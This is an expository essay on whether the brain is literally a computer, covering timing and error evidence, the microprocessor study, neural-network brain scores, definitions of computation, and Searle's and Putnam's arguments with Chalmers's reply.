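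Pylyshyn also imagines a box that sends out electrical pulses. Double pulses usually come before single ones, but the order reverses after a particular pattern of long and short pulses. A program that reproduced this behaviour would be easy to write but would teach us almost nothing about how the box works. The box is sending English words in Morse code, in which a single pulse is E, a double pulse is I and the long and short pattern is C. The regularity comes from the spelling rule "i before e, except after c". If someone made the box send German, the regularity would vanish without any change to the wiring.

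Pylyshyn calls the computer an existence proof that a system can obey physical laws and still behave in ways that we explain by what it represents, as when a program infers a diagnosis from a list of symptoms. Writing a theory as a working program also guards against a common fault in theories of the mind, which is leaving an intelligent person inside the explanation. The old comparison between the brain and a telephone exchange, for example, needed an operator to connect the calls. A theory that runs as a program needs no such person, but many different programs would pass that test.

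### Narrowing the candidates

Several algorithms may give the same answers, but they rarely take the same time or make the same kinds of errors. Researchers can use these differences to rule out some of the algorithms.

When we compare different machines, how the time grows is more informative than the raw time. A computer finishes 40 instructions long before anybody can turn a crank thirteen times, although both use repeated addition. If we double the multiplier, repeated addition takes about twice as long on either machine, whereas halving and doubling needs only one more pass. Pylyshyn calls a match in how time grows complexity equivalence, and he thinks psychologists can look for it by measuring people's response times.

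In a 1966 experiment that Buller describes, Saul Sternberg showed people lists of one to six digits and then asked whether a particular digit had been on the list. Their response times rose steadily with the length of the list but did not depend on where in the list the digit was. Sternberg concluded that they checked the whole list every time, even after finding the digit. The obvious method, stopping when the digit turns up, would take three and a half comparisons on average for a digit on a list of six, instead of six. Buller takes the result as a warning not to assume that the brain uses the most economical algorithm.

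The psychologist James Townsend later showed that searching all the digits at once can produce the same times, if each comparison slows down when there are more to make.

Buller objects more generally that timing can help us choose between algorithms only if each kind of step in the computation corresponds to one kind of brain state. Otherwise a longer time might mean that the brain carried out the same steps in a slower way. He concludes that we have to study the algorithms and the brain together. This seems right, though his condition is perhaps a little too strict. It would be enough for the different ways of carrying out a step to take roughly the same time, even if they had nothing else in common.

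Mistakes can distinguish algorithms even when timing cannot. Suppose a system loses one addition while multiplying 13 by 11. Repeated addition will always give 132, because each addition contributes 11. Halving and doubling may give 132, 99 or 55, depending on whether the 11, the 44 or the 88 is missing. A person who multiplies 78 by 11 by writing the sum of the two digits between them, and forgets to carry, will say 7158, which would be a very odd mistake by any other method.

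Researchers have studied children's subtraction in this way. A child who always takes the smaller digit from the larger will answer 45 to 52 − 17, and will make the same kind of mistake on the next problem. Pylyshyn describes a model called BUGGY, by John Seely Brown and Richard Burton, that explained many apparently random errors as the result of a large set of detailed rules, some of them faulty. Marr relied on similar evidence about vision. He and Tomaso Poggio had devised two algorithms, based on the same computational theory, for combining the images from our two eyes to see depth. Experiments on human vision convinced them that the brain uses something roughly like the second algorithm, not the first.

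The best-known argument of this type is the hundred-step argument, which the computer scientists Jerome Feldman and Dana Ballard put forward in 1982. It works like the earlier calculation about recognising a face. In *Computing with Structured Connectionist Networks*, Feldman, Fanty and colleagues (1987) apply it to tasks such as naming a picture or deciding whether a sound is an English noun. They estimate that the brain does these in about a hundred sequential steps, while the best AI programs of the time needed millions.

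The two multiplication programs show what such a limit can rule out. If every instruction took five milliseconds, repeated addition would need 15 seconds to multiply 1,000 by 11, and halving and doubling would need about a quarter of a second. If we knew that a system with parts this slow had answered in half a second, we could rule out repeated addition but not halving and doubling. We could not learn this from the answer alone, because both programs have the same input–output function for these numbers.

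Limits on the number of parts work similarly. About a million nerve fibres come from each eye. A million points in an image form about 500 billion pairs, several times the number of neurons in the brain, so the brain can't have a separate neuron to detect the line between each pair. Feldman also estimates that one neuron firing at a hundred spikes a second can convey about five bits, enough for a single letter. One of Turing's ten-digit instructions contains about 33 bits, so if the brain sends messages that complicated, it must use many neurons.

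Feldman and colleagues also built a network that works within the time limit. It interprets the Necker cube, a line drawing of a cube that seems to flip between two positions. Each of its 26 units stands for one interpretation of a corner, a line or the whole cube. Units with compatible interpretations excite each other, and units with conflicting interpretations inhibit each other. All the units change at the same time until one consistent set dominates, so the network can settle on an interpretation in few steps.

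The hundred-step argument shows that the brain is very unlikely to do these quick tasks by a long series of small steps, with one neural response for each. It doesn't show that a serial computer couldn't do what the brain does, because, as Marr points out, we can always rewrite a parallel program as a serial one. Some people have taken the argument to prove more than it does. Fodor and Pylyshyn, who criticised connectionism (the approach that models the mind with networks like this one), noted the argument's appeal to theorists who think that serial machines are too weak.

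A defender of stored programs could reply that a step in the brain's program might be much bigger than a single computer instruction. Thousands of neurons might compare a picture with everything in memory in one step, and a hundred such steps could achieve a lot. If Gallistel and King are right that neurons store numbers in molecules, some of the work might also happen inside cells, faster than spikes can travel between them. Both replies keep the idea of a sequence of steps but make the brain less like a von Neumann machine. The hundred-step limit applies only to tasks that we do quickly. A person who multiplies 13 by 11 on paper in five seconds has time for about a thousand successive neural steps.

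## Tests of the inference from likeness to function

Timing and mistakes can rule out some accounts of how the brain does a task, but nobody can look up whether the remaining account is correct. Such a check is possible for the MOS 6502, a 1975 microprocessor used in the Apple I, because engineers know what every part of it does. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied the standard methods of neuroscience to this processor to see whether they would lead to what engineers already knew.

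### A microprocessor studied as if it were a brain

A team called Visual6502 had dissolved the chip's casing in hot acid, photographed the silicon and traced the connections between its 3,510 switching transistors. A simulator based on this wiring diagram let Jonas and Kording follow every transistor while the chip started up Donkey Kong, Space Invaders or Pitfall. They ran ten seconds of each game, with nobody playing, and treated the three games as three kinds of behaviour. They hoped to find the kind of description taught in an engineering course, in which the processor fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it and switches on the parts that carry it out.

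Neurologists learn about a brain region by studying what people can't do after it is damaged. Jonas and Kording imitated such damage in a chip by forcing its transistors to stay on, one at a time. They counted the chip as unable to run a game if it never drew the game's first frame.

| Games lost | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| None | 1,565 |
| One | 186 |
| Two | 200 |
| All three | 1,560 |

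The chip has no transistors specialized for Donkey Kong or Pitfall, although 186 transistors each stopped only one game when disabled. The transistors make up simple circuits, such as adders, that any program can use. A fault in an adder might stop a game that does a particular sum while starting up, but not affect another game that never does that sum. Testing three different games would probably have produced a different list of transistors that stopped only one.

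Neuroscientists also plot how often a neuron fires against some property of what the animal sees, such as brightness. If the rate depends strongly on brightness, they call the neuron tuned to it. Jonas and Kording counted each time a transistor switched from off to on as a spike and plotted the rate against the brightness of the last pixel drawn. A few transistors were strongly tuned, and some of their curves had a single clear peak. Yet none of the five transistors they showed had a direct role in setting a pixel's brightness. The tuning probably came from differences between stages of the game, since both the program's activity and what it draws may change from one stage to the next.

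Misleading cases like these can outnumber the real ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 50 neurons in a group of 1,000 help to work out brightness, and that 80% of them show tuning, as do 10% of the other 950. Then 40 tuned neurons would help to work out brightness and 95 would not, so only about 30% of the tuned neurons would be ones that help.

Jonas and Kording then averaged the activity of neighbouring transistors over larger areas of the chip, much as an electrode in the brain picks up many cells at once. The averaged signals had rhythms that differed from region to region and a brain-like mixture of frequencies, but in the chip these rhythms are by-products of the computation. Granger causality, a method that tests whether past activity in one place helps to predict activity in another, did somewhat better. It correctly showed that the registers (small stores inside the processor)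 affect the accumulator, which holds the results of arithmetic. But it missed the accumulator's effect on the registers in Pitfall, and in Donkey Kong it linked two parts of the decoder that work independently.

Finally, they reduced the activity of all 3,510 transistors during Space Invaders to six patterns, a number they chose because it gave the most interpretable results. They compared the patterns with 25 signals whose purpose they knew. One pattern followed the chip's clock, and another followed the switching between reading from memory and writing to it. Both findings are true, but neither comes close to showing that the chip carries out stored instructions.

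The likeness between the chip's activity and the brain's doesn't show that the brain is probably a processor. Both, for example, have rhythms with a rich mixture of frequencies. Jonas and Kording point out that people often take the brain's mixture as a clue to its particular biology, whereas the chip's comes from one kind of simple switch. So the mixture may be another likeness that we would expect between two systems whatever they do.

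### Replies to the microprocessor study

Terrence Sejnowski, a computational neuroscientist, called the comparison "provocative, but misleading" in Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain*. He pointed out that brain circuits evolved over millions of years, change with learning and can often compensate for one another's failures. In the brain, he said, "the software is the hardware". He concluded that we shouldn't expect methods that suit one system to suit the other. Anthony Zador, another neuroscientist, thought the study put into words what most thoughtful people in the field already believed.

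Some of the differences make the chip easier to analyse than a brain. It has one type of transistor and no randomness, and the researchers could observe and change anything they liked. But Sejnowski's remark about software is a serious objection, because the same transistors run all three games, so what they do depends heavily on a program held elsewhere. If a neuron's connections fix its job, its tuning may tell us more about that job than a transistor's tuning tells us about the transistor's. Jonas and Kording accept that studying tuning is more justified in brains to the extent that brain areas are specialised, though they suspect some of this specialisation is an illusion.

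In *Neuroscience Needs Behavior*, Krakauer, Ghazanfar and colleagues object to what the study counted as behaviour, because ten seconds of a game that nobody is playing is only a fragment of activity. An engineer who wanted to copy the machine would first study how the figures move, how the score changes and what the joystick does, and would then ask how the chip makes this happen. Krakauer and colleagues think that even a complete recording of a whole game would not have helped without a hypothesis to test, because the data contain endless patterns and nothing shows which ones are important.

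This is more an explanation of the failure than a rebuttal, and Jonas and Kording largely agree with it. They write that the most obvious help would have been better theories, since anyone who knew that processors contain adders could have looked for one. *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) also treats the study as a case of missing theory rather than missing data.

The study therefore refutes the idea that enough data, analysed with these methods, will always reveal how a system works. It doesn't show that the methods fail as badly on brains, and it gives no reason to think that brains are built like the 6502. Jonas and Kording advise scepticism about generalising from processors to brains.

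### Scoring a network against a brain

Researchers can also compare the brain with a system that does one of its jobs, such as an artificial neural network (layers of simple units) trained to name the object in a photograph. They show the same pictures to the network and to a person or a monkey, then calculate how alike the responses are, commonly with one of two kinds of score.

A similarity score compares which pictures each system treats as alike. *Dynamics of scene representations in the human brain* describes the method for 48 pictures and a network of eight layers. For each of the 1,128 pairs of pictures, the researchers calculate how different the network's two responses are, and do the same for the brain. Suppose there are only three pictures, two of beaches and one of a kitchen. In the network, the beaches differ from each other by 0.1, and the kitchen differs from them by 0.8 and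 0.9. In the brain, the same differences are 0.3, 0.7 and 0.8. The correlation between the two sets of differences is above 0.99, where 1 is the maximum, because both systems respond similarly to the two beaches and differently to the kitchen.

A prediction score measures how well the network's activity can be used to predict the brain's. One widely used set of tests, Brain-Score, includes predictions of this kind for several areas of the visual system. Huang, Ostrow and colleagues (2026), in *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation*, set out the calculation for inferior temporal cortex, an area important for recognising objects:

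1. Take recordings from 168 sites in the brains of monkeys that looked at 3,200 pictures of objects.
2. Show the network the same pictures and record the activity of the units in one layer.
3. Set aside a tenth of the pictures. Using the rest, find the weighted mixture of the network's units that best fits the responses at each site.
4. Use these mixtures to predict the responses to the pictures set aside, and calculate the correlation between prediction and recording at each site. Take the median site.
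5. Repeat until every tenth has had a turn, and average the ten results.
6. Divide by 0.82, the correlation between two halves of the recordings themselves, because the recordings are noisy.

An average correlation of 0.53 would therefore give a score of about 0.65. *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners* (2026) applies much the same procedure to human brain scans and recordings from monkeys.

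The third step makes it easier for the network to score well, because the fit can draw on any units in the layer, in whatever proportions work best. No single unit has to behave like a neuron. A high score shows that we can easily predict the brain's responses from information in the layer, but not that the network and the brain produced or used that information in the same way.

### Strong matches

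Even so, some of the matches are impressive. Cadieu, Hong and colleagues (2014) reported in *Deep Neural Networks Rival the Representation of Primate IT Cortex* that the networks of the time rivalled inferior temporal cortex as a basis for recognising objects seen only briefly.

Two years later, *Comparison of deep neural networks to spatio-temporal cortical dynamics* compared a network with people's brains, using scans of blood flow to show where responses occurred and measurements of magnetic fields outside the head to show when. The order of the network's layers matched the order of the stages of human vision, both from low-level to high-level areas and over the first few hundred milliseconds. The network had learned to sort objects into categories, not to imitate a brain, so nobody had built this match in. A matching order across many areas and moments is also less likely to arise by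 chance than a single good correlation.

However, any system that recognises objects by building up from edges to shapes to whole things may go through similar stages in a similar order, whatever happens within each stage, and this could also explain the match. The study's control experiments partly support this explanation, because the network's architecture alone gave some similarity to the brain, but the ordering appeared only after training on a realistic task. The result is therefore good evidence that the task shapes both systems, and weaker evidence that they carry it out by the same algorithm.

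### Different networks with similar scores

Quite different networks score about the same, so a high score is not strong evidence that a network works like the brain. *Only Brains Align with Brains* (2026) lists scores region by region for networks that include photo classifiers, systems that match pictures with captions and systems trained on video. In one set of scores, nine of these networks score between 0.12 and 0.17.

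*Universal dimensions of visual representation* (2025) helps to explain this. The researchers broke down the activity of 19 networks with different designs, all trained to classify the same pictures, into nearly 150,000 dimensions, or patterns of variation across pictures. Most dimensions were specific to one network and absent from the brain, but a small group appeared in nearly all the networks and in the brain. The same was true of nine networks that shared a design but had learned different tasks. This is reasonable encouragement for defenders of the comparison, since systems with different histories came to represent pictures in some of the same ways. But if nearly every network has the dimensions that match the brain, we can't use them to tell which network works most like it.

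Huang and colleagues changed a network's score while hardly changing what the network did. A large network can give nearly the same answers with many different settings of its connections. They repeatedly made small changes to the connections that would barely affect the answers, choosing changes that pushed the score up or down and correcting any drift in the answers after each one. The network they started with had 86 million adjustable numbers and ranked highest on Brain-Score's neural leaderboard. Its score for inferior temporal cortex ranged from 0.618 to 0.719, although it still gave the same top answer for at least 94% of the pictures. That range of 0.101 was wider than the 0.074 spread among seven networks with different designs.

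The result is a little weaker than the range of 0.101 implies, because that range comes from the pictures and recording sites that guided the changes. For pictures and sites that played no part in the changes, the range was 0.039, about half the spread between designs. A smaller network, the lowest scorer of the seven, moved from 0.546 to 0.627 on pictures held back from the process. Even if the range is only 0.039, a lead of a few hundredths in a ranking is poor evidence that one network works more like a brain than another.

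Researchers have begun to compare networks with brains on more than a single accuracy score. *Beyond Prediction Accuracy* (2026) uses brain scans of eight people who looked at the same natural pictures. It finds which dimensions of one person's brain responses can be recovered from other people's, then checks whether a network recovers the same ones. The researchers conclude that prediction accuracy alone can hide mismatches between a network and a brain. For example, two networks could score equally well even if one captured the dimensions that people share and the other predicted responses from something else.

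Scores are more useful when the networks differ in one respect at a time. *Diverse task-driven modeling of macaque V4* studied an intermediate visual area in monkeys using 23 networks with the same architecture, trained on the same pictures for different tasks. Any difference in how well they predicted the neurons' responses must therefore come from the task. The researchers concluded that the area is specialised towards tasks concerned with meaning, such as recognising objects. This conclusion about the area's function doesn't require the networks to work like neurons.

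### Why prediction does not establish mechanism

Guest and Martin (2023), in *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks*, examine the reasoning that leads from a good score to a claim about the brain. They reconstruct it like this:

1. If a model correlates with human behaviour or brain activity, it does what humans do.
2. This model correlates with human behaviour or brain activity.
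3. Therefore this model does what humans do.

The conclusion follows from the steps, but the first step is false, and Guest and Martin doubt that anyone would defend it explicitly. Networks that correlate well with people's responses to ordinary photographs can label a panda a gibbon after changes to the photograph too small for a person to notice. Researchers who find such an error usually try to improve the network. They don't conclude that it never correlated with people, as the first step would require. Guest and Martin also cite a more extreme warning from Guido Meijer, who showed in 2021 that neurons in a mouse's brain correlate with the price of a cryptocurrency.

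Researchers can reasonably believe that if a model does what humans do, it will correlate with human data. But it doesn't follow that a model that correlates well with human data does what humans do. Logicians call this mistake affirming the consequent. If it has rained, the street is wet, but a street can also be wet because somebody has washed a car.

Guest and Martin illustrate the problem with two clocks that look the same from outside, one clockwork and one digital. Both tell the time, but we can't learn how the clockwork one works by opening the digital one. Guest and Martin also state the mistake as an argument from analogy: digital clocks display the time, clockwork clocks display the time and need winding, so digital clocks need winding. Following Norton, they hold that only some fact about clocks could support the conclusion, and no such fact exists.

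Different animals can do the same task by different methods. A barn owl and a gerbil can both locate a sound in the dark from the tiny difference between its arrival times at the two ears. In 1948 the psychologist Lloyd Jeffress suggested how a brain might do this. Suppose a sound reaches the left ear 50 millionths of a second before the right. If the signal from the left ear takes a path that is slower by the same amount, the two signals will reach a certain neuron together and make it fire. Other neurons, with other delays, respond to sounds from other directions, so which neuron fires shows where the sound is. Experiments largely confirmed this in owls, but Krakauer and colleagues report that gerbils use a different algorithm and different circuits. Someone who had inferred the gerbil's method from the owl's because both can do the same task would have been wrong, even though both animals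 have brains.

Scientists often accept a theory because it would explain what they observe, and Guest and Martin acknowledge that this kind of inference has the same form as affirming the consequent. So despite the logical criticism, a good score can still be evidence that a network works like the brain, but only to the extent that networks that work differently would be less likely to reach it.

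The same caution applies when a model succeeds without a feature that people attribute to the brain. Nai Ding and colleagues played people a steady stream of words in which every two words formed a phrase and every four formed a sentence. The listeners' brain activity had a rhythm for the words, a slower one for the phrases and an even slower one for the sentences, which suggested that the brain was assembling sentences. Stefan Frank and Jinbiao Yang then produced the same three rhythms from a model that represents the meanings of individual words and never assembles sentences. Some people took this as proof that the brain doesn't assemble sentences either, but *Inferring the nature of linguistic computations in the brain* argues that this doesn't follow and that Frank and Yang never claimed it. The model shows only that the rhythms could occur without sentence-building, so they are weaker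 evidence for it than they first seemed.

### Tests on which rival accounts disagree

The two explanations of the rhythms could be tested against each other with streams in which the same four kinds of word keep recurring in an order that never makes a sentence. The slowest rhythm should persist if the brain merely responds to the regular return of certain kinds of word, but should weaken or disappear if the rhythm comes from assembling sentences.

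The most direct test is often to change something inside the system. Jones and Kording (2019), in *Quantifying the role of neurons for behavior is a mediation question*, say that many neuroscientists aim to find out how neurons are involved in the causal chain from stimulus to behaviour. We can't learn this from a tuning curve, because a neuron may be tuned to something without passing that information on to anything that affects behaviour. If we hold the stimulus constant, alter the neuron's activity and see the behaviour change as predicted, we have much better evidence that the neuron is part of the chain.

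Intervening isn't enough by itself, though. Jonas and Kording intervened on the 186 apparently specialised transistors, but recorded only whether a game started. Suppose we suspect that a certain wire in the adder carries a 1 from the third binary digit to the fourth, which is worth eight. We could test this by fixing the wire at 1 and giving the chip simple sums. One plus one should now come out as 10, because the unwanted carry adds eight. Four plus four should still come out as 8, because that sum needs the carry anyway. If only Donkey Kong needed the wire, both sums would be correct. The chip has to run chosen sums for this test, and Jonas and Kording say that their own experiments on single transistors would have meant far more if they had controlled the code the chip was running.

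Two systems can match on a task and still differ when conditions change, as experiments by Huang and colleagues show. They trained small networks to remember three binary values, which make eight possible combinations. The trained networks held each combination as a fixed state of their 64 units. The researchers then changed the networks' settings in ways that preserved the outputs, and reached a network whose internal state kept drifting within eight separate regions while its answers stayed right. Other altered networks were also more than 99.9% accurate on the original task, but one recovered less well than the original when its internal state was disturbed, and another lost its memories when the delay grew longer. Someone comparing a network with an animal's memory could run both tests, lengthening the delay and briefly disturbing the activity during it.

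Shared errors are useful evidence where researchers can't intervene, because two systems that both do well must agree on most questions whether or not they work alike. Suppose a person and a network each name 80% of a set of pictures correctly. If their mistakes were unrelated, we would expect both to be right on 64% of the pictures and both wrong on 4%, so they would agree on 68% by chance. If they agree on 84%, that is halfway between chance and perfect agreement, which gives them a score of 0.5 on a measure called error consistency. The score is 0 for unrelated mistakes and 1 when the two always fail on the same pictures.

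*Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century* (2023) applies Guest and Martin's reasoning to language models, arguing that a model that does well without making the mistakes human learners make is a poor model of how humans learn. English-speaking children, for instance, often say "goed" for a while, although they hear "went". A program that learned the correct forms without such a stage would fail this test.

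Agreement in errors can also mislead. Huang and colleagues changed the internal activity of a picture-recognising network until it resembled the original less than independently trained networks did. The altered network still had an error consistency of about 0.75 with the original, so the two mostly failed on the same pictures. The two networks chose the same label for about 85% of ordinary photographs, but for only about 60% of sketches. Pictures unlike those a network learned from are therefore better for finding differences between two networks, or between a network and a person.

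## Whether the brain is literally a computer

Prediction scores and shared errors measure how closely two things resemble each other. Some defenders of the computer comparison think resemblance is irrelevant. In their view, the brain is a computer in the way that a whale is a mammal, so the claim doesn't rest on an analogy. If they are right, the differences between a brain and a laptop don't count against their claim, because members of one class can differ greatly. Whether they are right depends on what a computer is, and they disagree about that.

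### Four definitions

Turing and his contemporaries worked out which functions machines can compute, but their theory doesn't specify which physical objects are computing. The philosopher Corey Maley, who argues in *How (and Why) to Think that the Brain is Literally a Computer* that the brain is one, compares this to counting clouds. We can use number theory to determine whether 17 is prime. To determine whether the number of clouds in a photograph is prime, we also need a way to decide where one cloud stops and the next begins, perhaps from meteorology.

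Blake Richards and Timothy Lillicrap, who work on both brains and AI, define a computer as "some physical machinery that can in theory compute any computable function". Brette (2022) quotes this definition in *Brains as Computers* in order to dispute it. The definition again requires universality, and it fits how computer scientists use the word, since they speak of DNA computers and quantum computers but don't call a thrown ball a computer, although its path is easy to calculate. Richards and Lillicrap conclude that brains are literally computers, for two reasons. First, a person with pencil and paper can carry out any program, given enough time. Second, networks of artificial neurons can compute any computable function, so networks of real neurons, which are probably at least as capable, can too.

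The pencil-and-paper argument covers only people who can follow written instructions. Brette, a neuroscientist, accepts that an educated adult might count as a computer in this sense, but a cat or a young child would not. Brette answers the argument from networks by imagining a large pile of electronic components. For any computable function, somebody could in theory wire the pile into a circuit that computes it. The pile still isn't a computer, because a computer needs machinery that takes in instructions and carries them out. A brain has no machinery for wiring up its neurons on request.

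Brette defines a computer as something programmable, and a program as a set of explicit instructions that fixes in advance how the system will behave. This makes it hard to say who programs the brain. The neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield believed that the mind is separate from the brain and programs it, but few neuroscientists believe that now. They may say instead that evolution programs the brain, or that the brain programs itself by learning, but Brette regards both as metaphors. Evolution keeps some random changes and loses others, without writing instructions. A brain that could really program itself could give itself any program, but a cat, for example, cannot program itself to play chess.

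People can take instructions in a way that is quite like loading a program. For example, someone can play a new card game a few minutes after hearing the rules. But this is only a small part of what brains do, and nobody learned to see by following instructions.

Brette also distinguishes an algorithm from a law. The planets move according to laws without carrying out the steps of an algorithm. Hodgkin and Huxley's equations for the spike describe how several physical quantities change together. A computer solves these equations in small steps, but the voltage in a real axon doesn't change in those steps.

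On Piccinini's mechanistic account, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems*, a system computes if it is a mechanism whose function is to process vehicles by rules. The system need not be universal or run a program. Vehicles are whatever carries the values, such as the voltages in a chip or the positions of the wheels in the crank calculator described earlier. The rules must not depend on most of the vehicles' physical details, so that the same computation could run in another material. A rock does not compute because it has no function. A stomach has a function, but it does not compute because digestion depends on the chemistry of the food.

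This account also explains how a computer can make mistakes. If a broken tooth stops the crank calculator from carrying, it will give 33 for 13 times 11. If computing were only a matter of causes and effects, we would have to say that the calculator was correctly computing some other mathematical function. On Piccinini's account, its function is to multiply, so it has failed to do what it is for.

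Maley, unlike Piccinini, requires that the vehicles represent something. On his definition, a device computes if a mechanism in it manipulates representations through the same property that does the representing. For example, a digital computer might represent 86 with five volts for each 1 in the number's binary form, and an analogue computer might represent it with 86 volts. A mechanism that changes those voltages in the right way is computing, but a hair dryer that warms the circuit is not.

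Maley's example of a nervous system that meets this definition is the noctuid moth's. The moth hears the bats that hunt it, and the nerve cells from its ear fire faster as the sound gets louder. The moth steers away from the sound when the firing rate is low, but makes rapid, erratic movements and may close its wings completely when the rate is high. The firing rate represents how close the bat is, and the circuits that drive the wings respond to that rate. Maley thinks that brains are probably analogue computers, which need not be programmable or universal. This claim can be tested, because we might find that a circuit has no representations, or that its mechanism responds to some other property of the cells.

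What we count as a representation determines how demanding this definition is, and Maley admits that neuroscientists could use the word more precisely. The metal strip in an old thermostat bends as the room warms, and when it bends far enough, it switches off the heating. If the moth's firing rate represents the closeness of a bat, it is hard to say why the bend in the strip doesn't represent the temperature.

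| Proposed by | A computer is | Laptop | Crank calculator | Brain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Richards and Lillicrap | Something that can in theory compute any computable function | Yes | No | Yes |
| Brette | Something programmable | Yes | No | Not literally |
| Piccinini | A mechanism with the function of processing vehicles by rules | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it has that function |
| Maley | A mechanism that manipulates representations through the property that represents | Yes | Yes | Yes, probably an analogue one |

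Two people can agree on every fact about the brain and still disagree about whether it is literally a computer, because they define "computer" differently. Richards and Lillicrap think the whole disagreement is about this definition, and they recommend dropping the dispute.

### Searle's argument

A more radical objection is that being a computer is not a fact about the brain at all. Searle, in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, his 1990 presidential address to the American Philosophical Association, argues for this in four steps:

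1. We define computation in terms of manipulating symbols, such as 0s and 1s.
2. Physics does not define symbols. Every symbol is a physical thing, but no physical feature makes it a symbol, or makes two things the same symbol.
3. So we don't discover computation in a physical system. We assign it to the system.
4. So nobody could discover that the brain is intrinsically a digital computer, although anybody could describe it as one.

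A computer's 0s and 1s are voltages that engineers have agreed to treat as digits, for example 4 volts as 0 and 7 volts as 1. Water in pipes would also work, and the philosopher Ned Block described logic gates that use cats, mice and cheese. Many philosophers welcome this freedom because it suggests that a mind could run on something other than a brain. Searle thinks it should worry them. A carburettor can be made of brass or steel but not of pigeons, because it has to have a certain physical effect. If we can make a computer out of nearly anything, then perhaps being a computer is not a matter of physical effects.

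Searle adds that the wall behind him is running WordStar, a word processor. A wall contains a vast number of moving molecules, and some pattern in their movements has the same form as the steps of the program. A big enough wall would be running every program, including any program that the brain runs. Saying that the brain is a computer would then be no more informative than saying that a wall is one.

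Searle compares computers with chairs. A natural object might be shaped like a chair, but it doesn't function as a chair until someone uses it as one. But hearts pump blood regardless of what anyone thinks of them.

Defenders of computational psychology often reply that the task can be broken into simpler ones. A computer multiplies six by eight by adding, it adds by manipulating binary digits, and at the bottom, switches only turn 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, so no little person inside has to understand multiplication. Searle answers that somebody still has to treat the states of the switches as 0s and 1s. The customer does this for a computer bought in a shop, but for the brain, he asks, "And who is the user?" We could also describe a nail as computing how far to go into a board from the force of the hammer and the density of the wood, but that would not help us understand hammering.

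Searle says the claim that the brain is a computer has no clear sense, and so "does not get up to the level of falsehood". This objection is separate from his Chinese room argument, which concerns whether a program is enough for understanding.

Block's voltage example helps to separate what is up to the observer from what isn't. Suppose a gate outputs 7 volts when both its inputs are at 7 volts, and 4 volts otherwise. If 7 volts means 1, the gate computes "and". If 4 volts means 1, it computes "or", because it outputs 4 volts whenever at least one input is at 4. The observer can therefore choose between "and" and "or", but no way of labelling the wires will make the gate compute "exactly one of the two". That function gives 1 for two of the four combinations of inputs and 0 for the other two, whereas this gate gives one output for a single combination and the other output for the remaining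 three, however the voltages are labelled. Searle is right that the labels come from us, but the gate's physical behaviour limits what we can describe it as computing.

### Putnam's rock

Searle offered no proof that his wall was running WordStar. Hilary Putnam had given something much closer to a proof in 1988, in an appendix to *Representation and Reality*. He concluded that every ordinary open system implements every finite automaton. An open system is one that its surroundings can affect, and a finite automaton is a machine with a fixed number of states, like Turing's wheel. *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (Chalmers, 1996) sets out Putnam's argument in detail before replying to it.

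One argument matches the states of a rock between 12:00 and 12:07 to those of an automaton that alternates between two states, A and B. Radiation and gravity from outside keep changing the rock slightly, so it is never in exactly the same total physical state twice. We can call the range of states it passes through in the first minute s1, the range for the second minute s2, and so on up to s7. We can then define a state a as being in s1, s3, s5 or s7, and a state b as being in s2, s4 or s6. Over the seven minutes the rock goes through a, b, a, b, a, b, a, just as the automaton goes through A, B, A, B, A, B, A. The argument doesn't depend on anything special about the rock or the automaton, so it should work for any open system and any automaton without inputs.

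Computational functionalism holds that implementing the right automaton is enough for having a mind. If that is true, then rocks have minds. Putnam took this as a reason to give up the view.

It is harder to show that a rock implements an automaton with inputs and outputs, because the rock would have to respond correctly to the inputs. For these automata, Putnam claimed only that any system with the right responses implements every automaton with those responses. One automaton might print 0 whatever number it receives, while another works out whether the number is prime and then prints 0 either way. By Putnam's argument, anything that always prints 0 is also testing for primes. The internal steps would then make no difference to which automaton a system implements, and a theory of mind based on them would reduce to a theory about behaviour.

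### Chalmers's reply

Chalmers objects that Putnam matched the rock to a record of one run of the automaton, and that implementing a machine takes more than that. Turing's three-position wheel, which a lever can stop, illustrates the objection. If nobody touches the lever for seven seconds, Putnam's method lets us pair the rock's successive states, r1 to r7, with the positions of the wheel.

| Second | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
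|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheel, if nobody touches the lever | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Rock | r1 | r2 | r3 | r4 | r5 | r6 | r7 |
| Wheel position that we pair with the rock's state | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Wheel, if someone holds the lever from second 3 to second 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

This run used only three of the six entries that describe the wheel, the ones for when the lever is free. For the rock to implement the wheel, it must also satisfy the other three. Suppose tapping the rock counts as holding the lever, and someone taps it just after second 3. The wheel would stay in position 3. But if the tap has no lasting effect, the rock will still go on to r4, which we have already paired with position 1.

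Chalmers argues that even the steps that did occur are too fragile to count as an implementation. If the surroundings had been slightly different at 12:03, the rock might have gone into a state that is neither a nor b. In a real implementation, each state must reliably cause the next, even if the surroundings vary slightly.

Chalmers then finds ways to rescue Putnam's argument. Suppose the rock contains a clock, which runs through its states whatever happens around it, and a dial, which stays wherever somebody sets it. Such a rock does implement every automaton without inputs. Now suppose the rock also keeps a lasting record of whether anyone tapped it each second. Each sequence of taps then leads to a different physical state, so we can pair each state with the correct wheel position, and all six entries are true. A device that always prints 0 would also count as a prime tester if it had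 a dial and kept a record of its inputs. Chalmers finds this counterintuitive but accepts it.

Chalmers concludes that the fault lies in describing a system by one overall state at a time. Brains and computers have many interacting parts, and a description should specify them. He therefore uses what he calls a combinatorial state automaton, which is a list of parts with a rule for how each part's next state depends on the inputs and the present states of the parts. A physical system implements it only if a separate region of the system corresponds to each part and the regions would affect one another as the rules specify in every possible combination of states.

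A net of three McCulloch–Pitts neurons can detect whether exactly one of two inputs is active. The neurons have eight combinations of states and the inputs have four, which makes 32 cases. To implement the net, a system needs three regions that each go into the right next state in all 32 cases. The marked rock can't do this. If we change the marks in only one region, that region's next state will depend on its own marks alone. A fake could succeed only if every region recorded the complete state of every other region at each step. A three-part fake would then triple in size at each step, and after 100 steps it would be about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times its original size.

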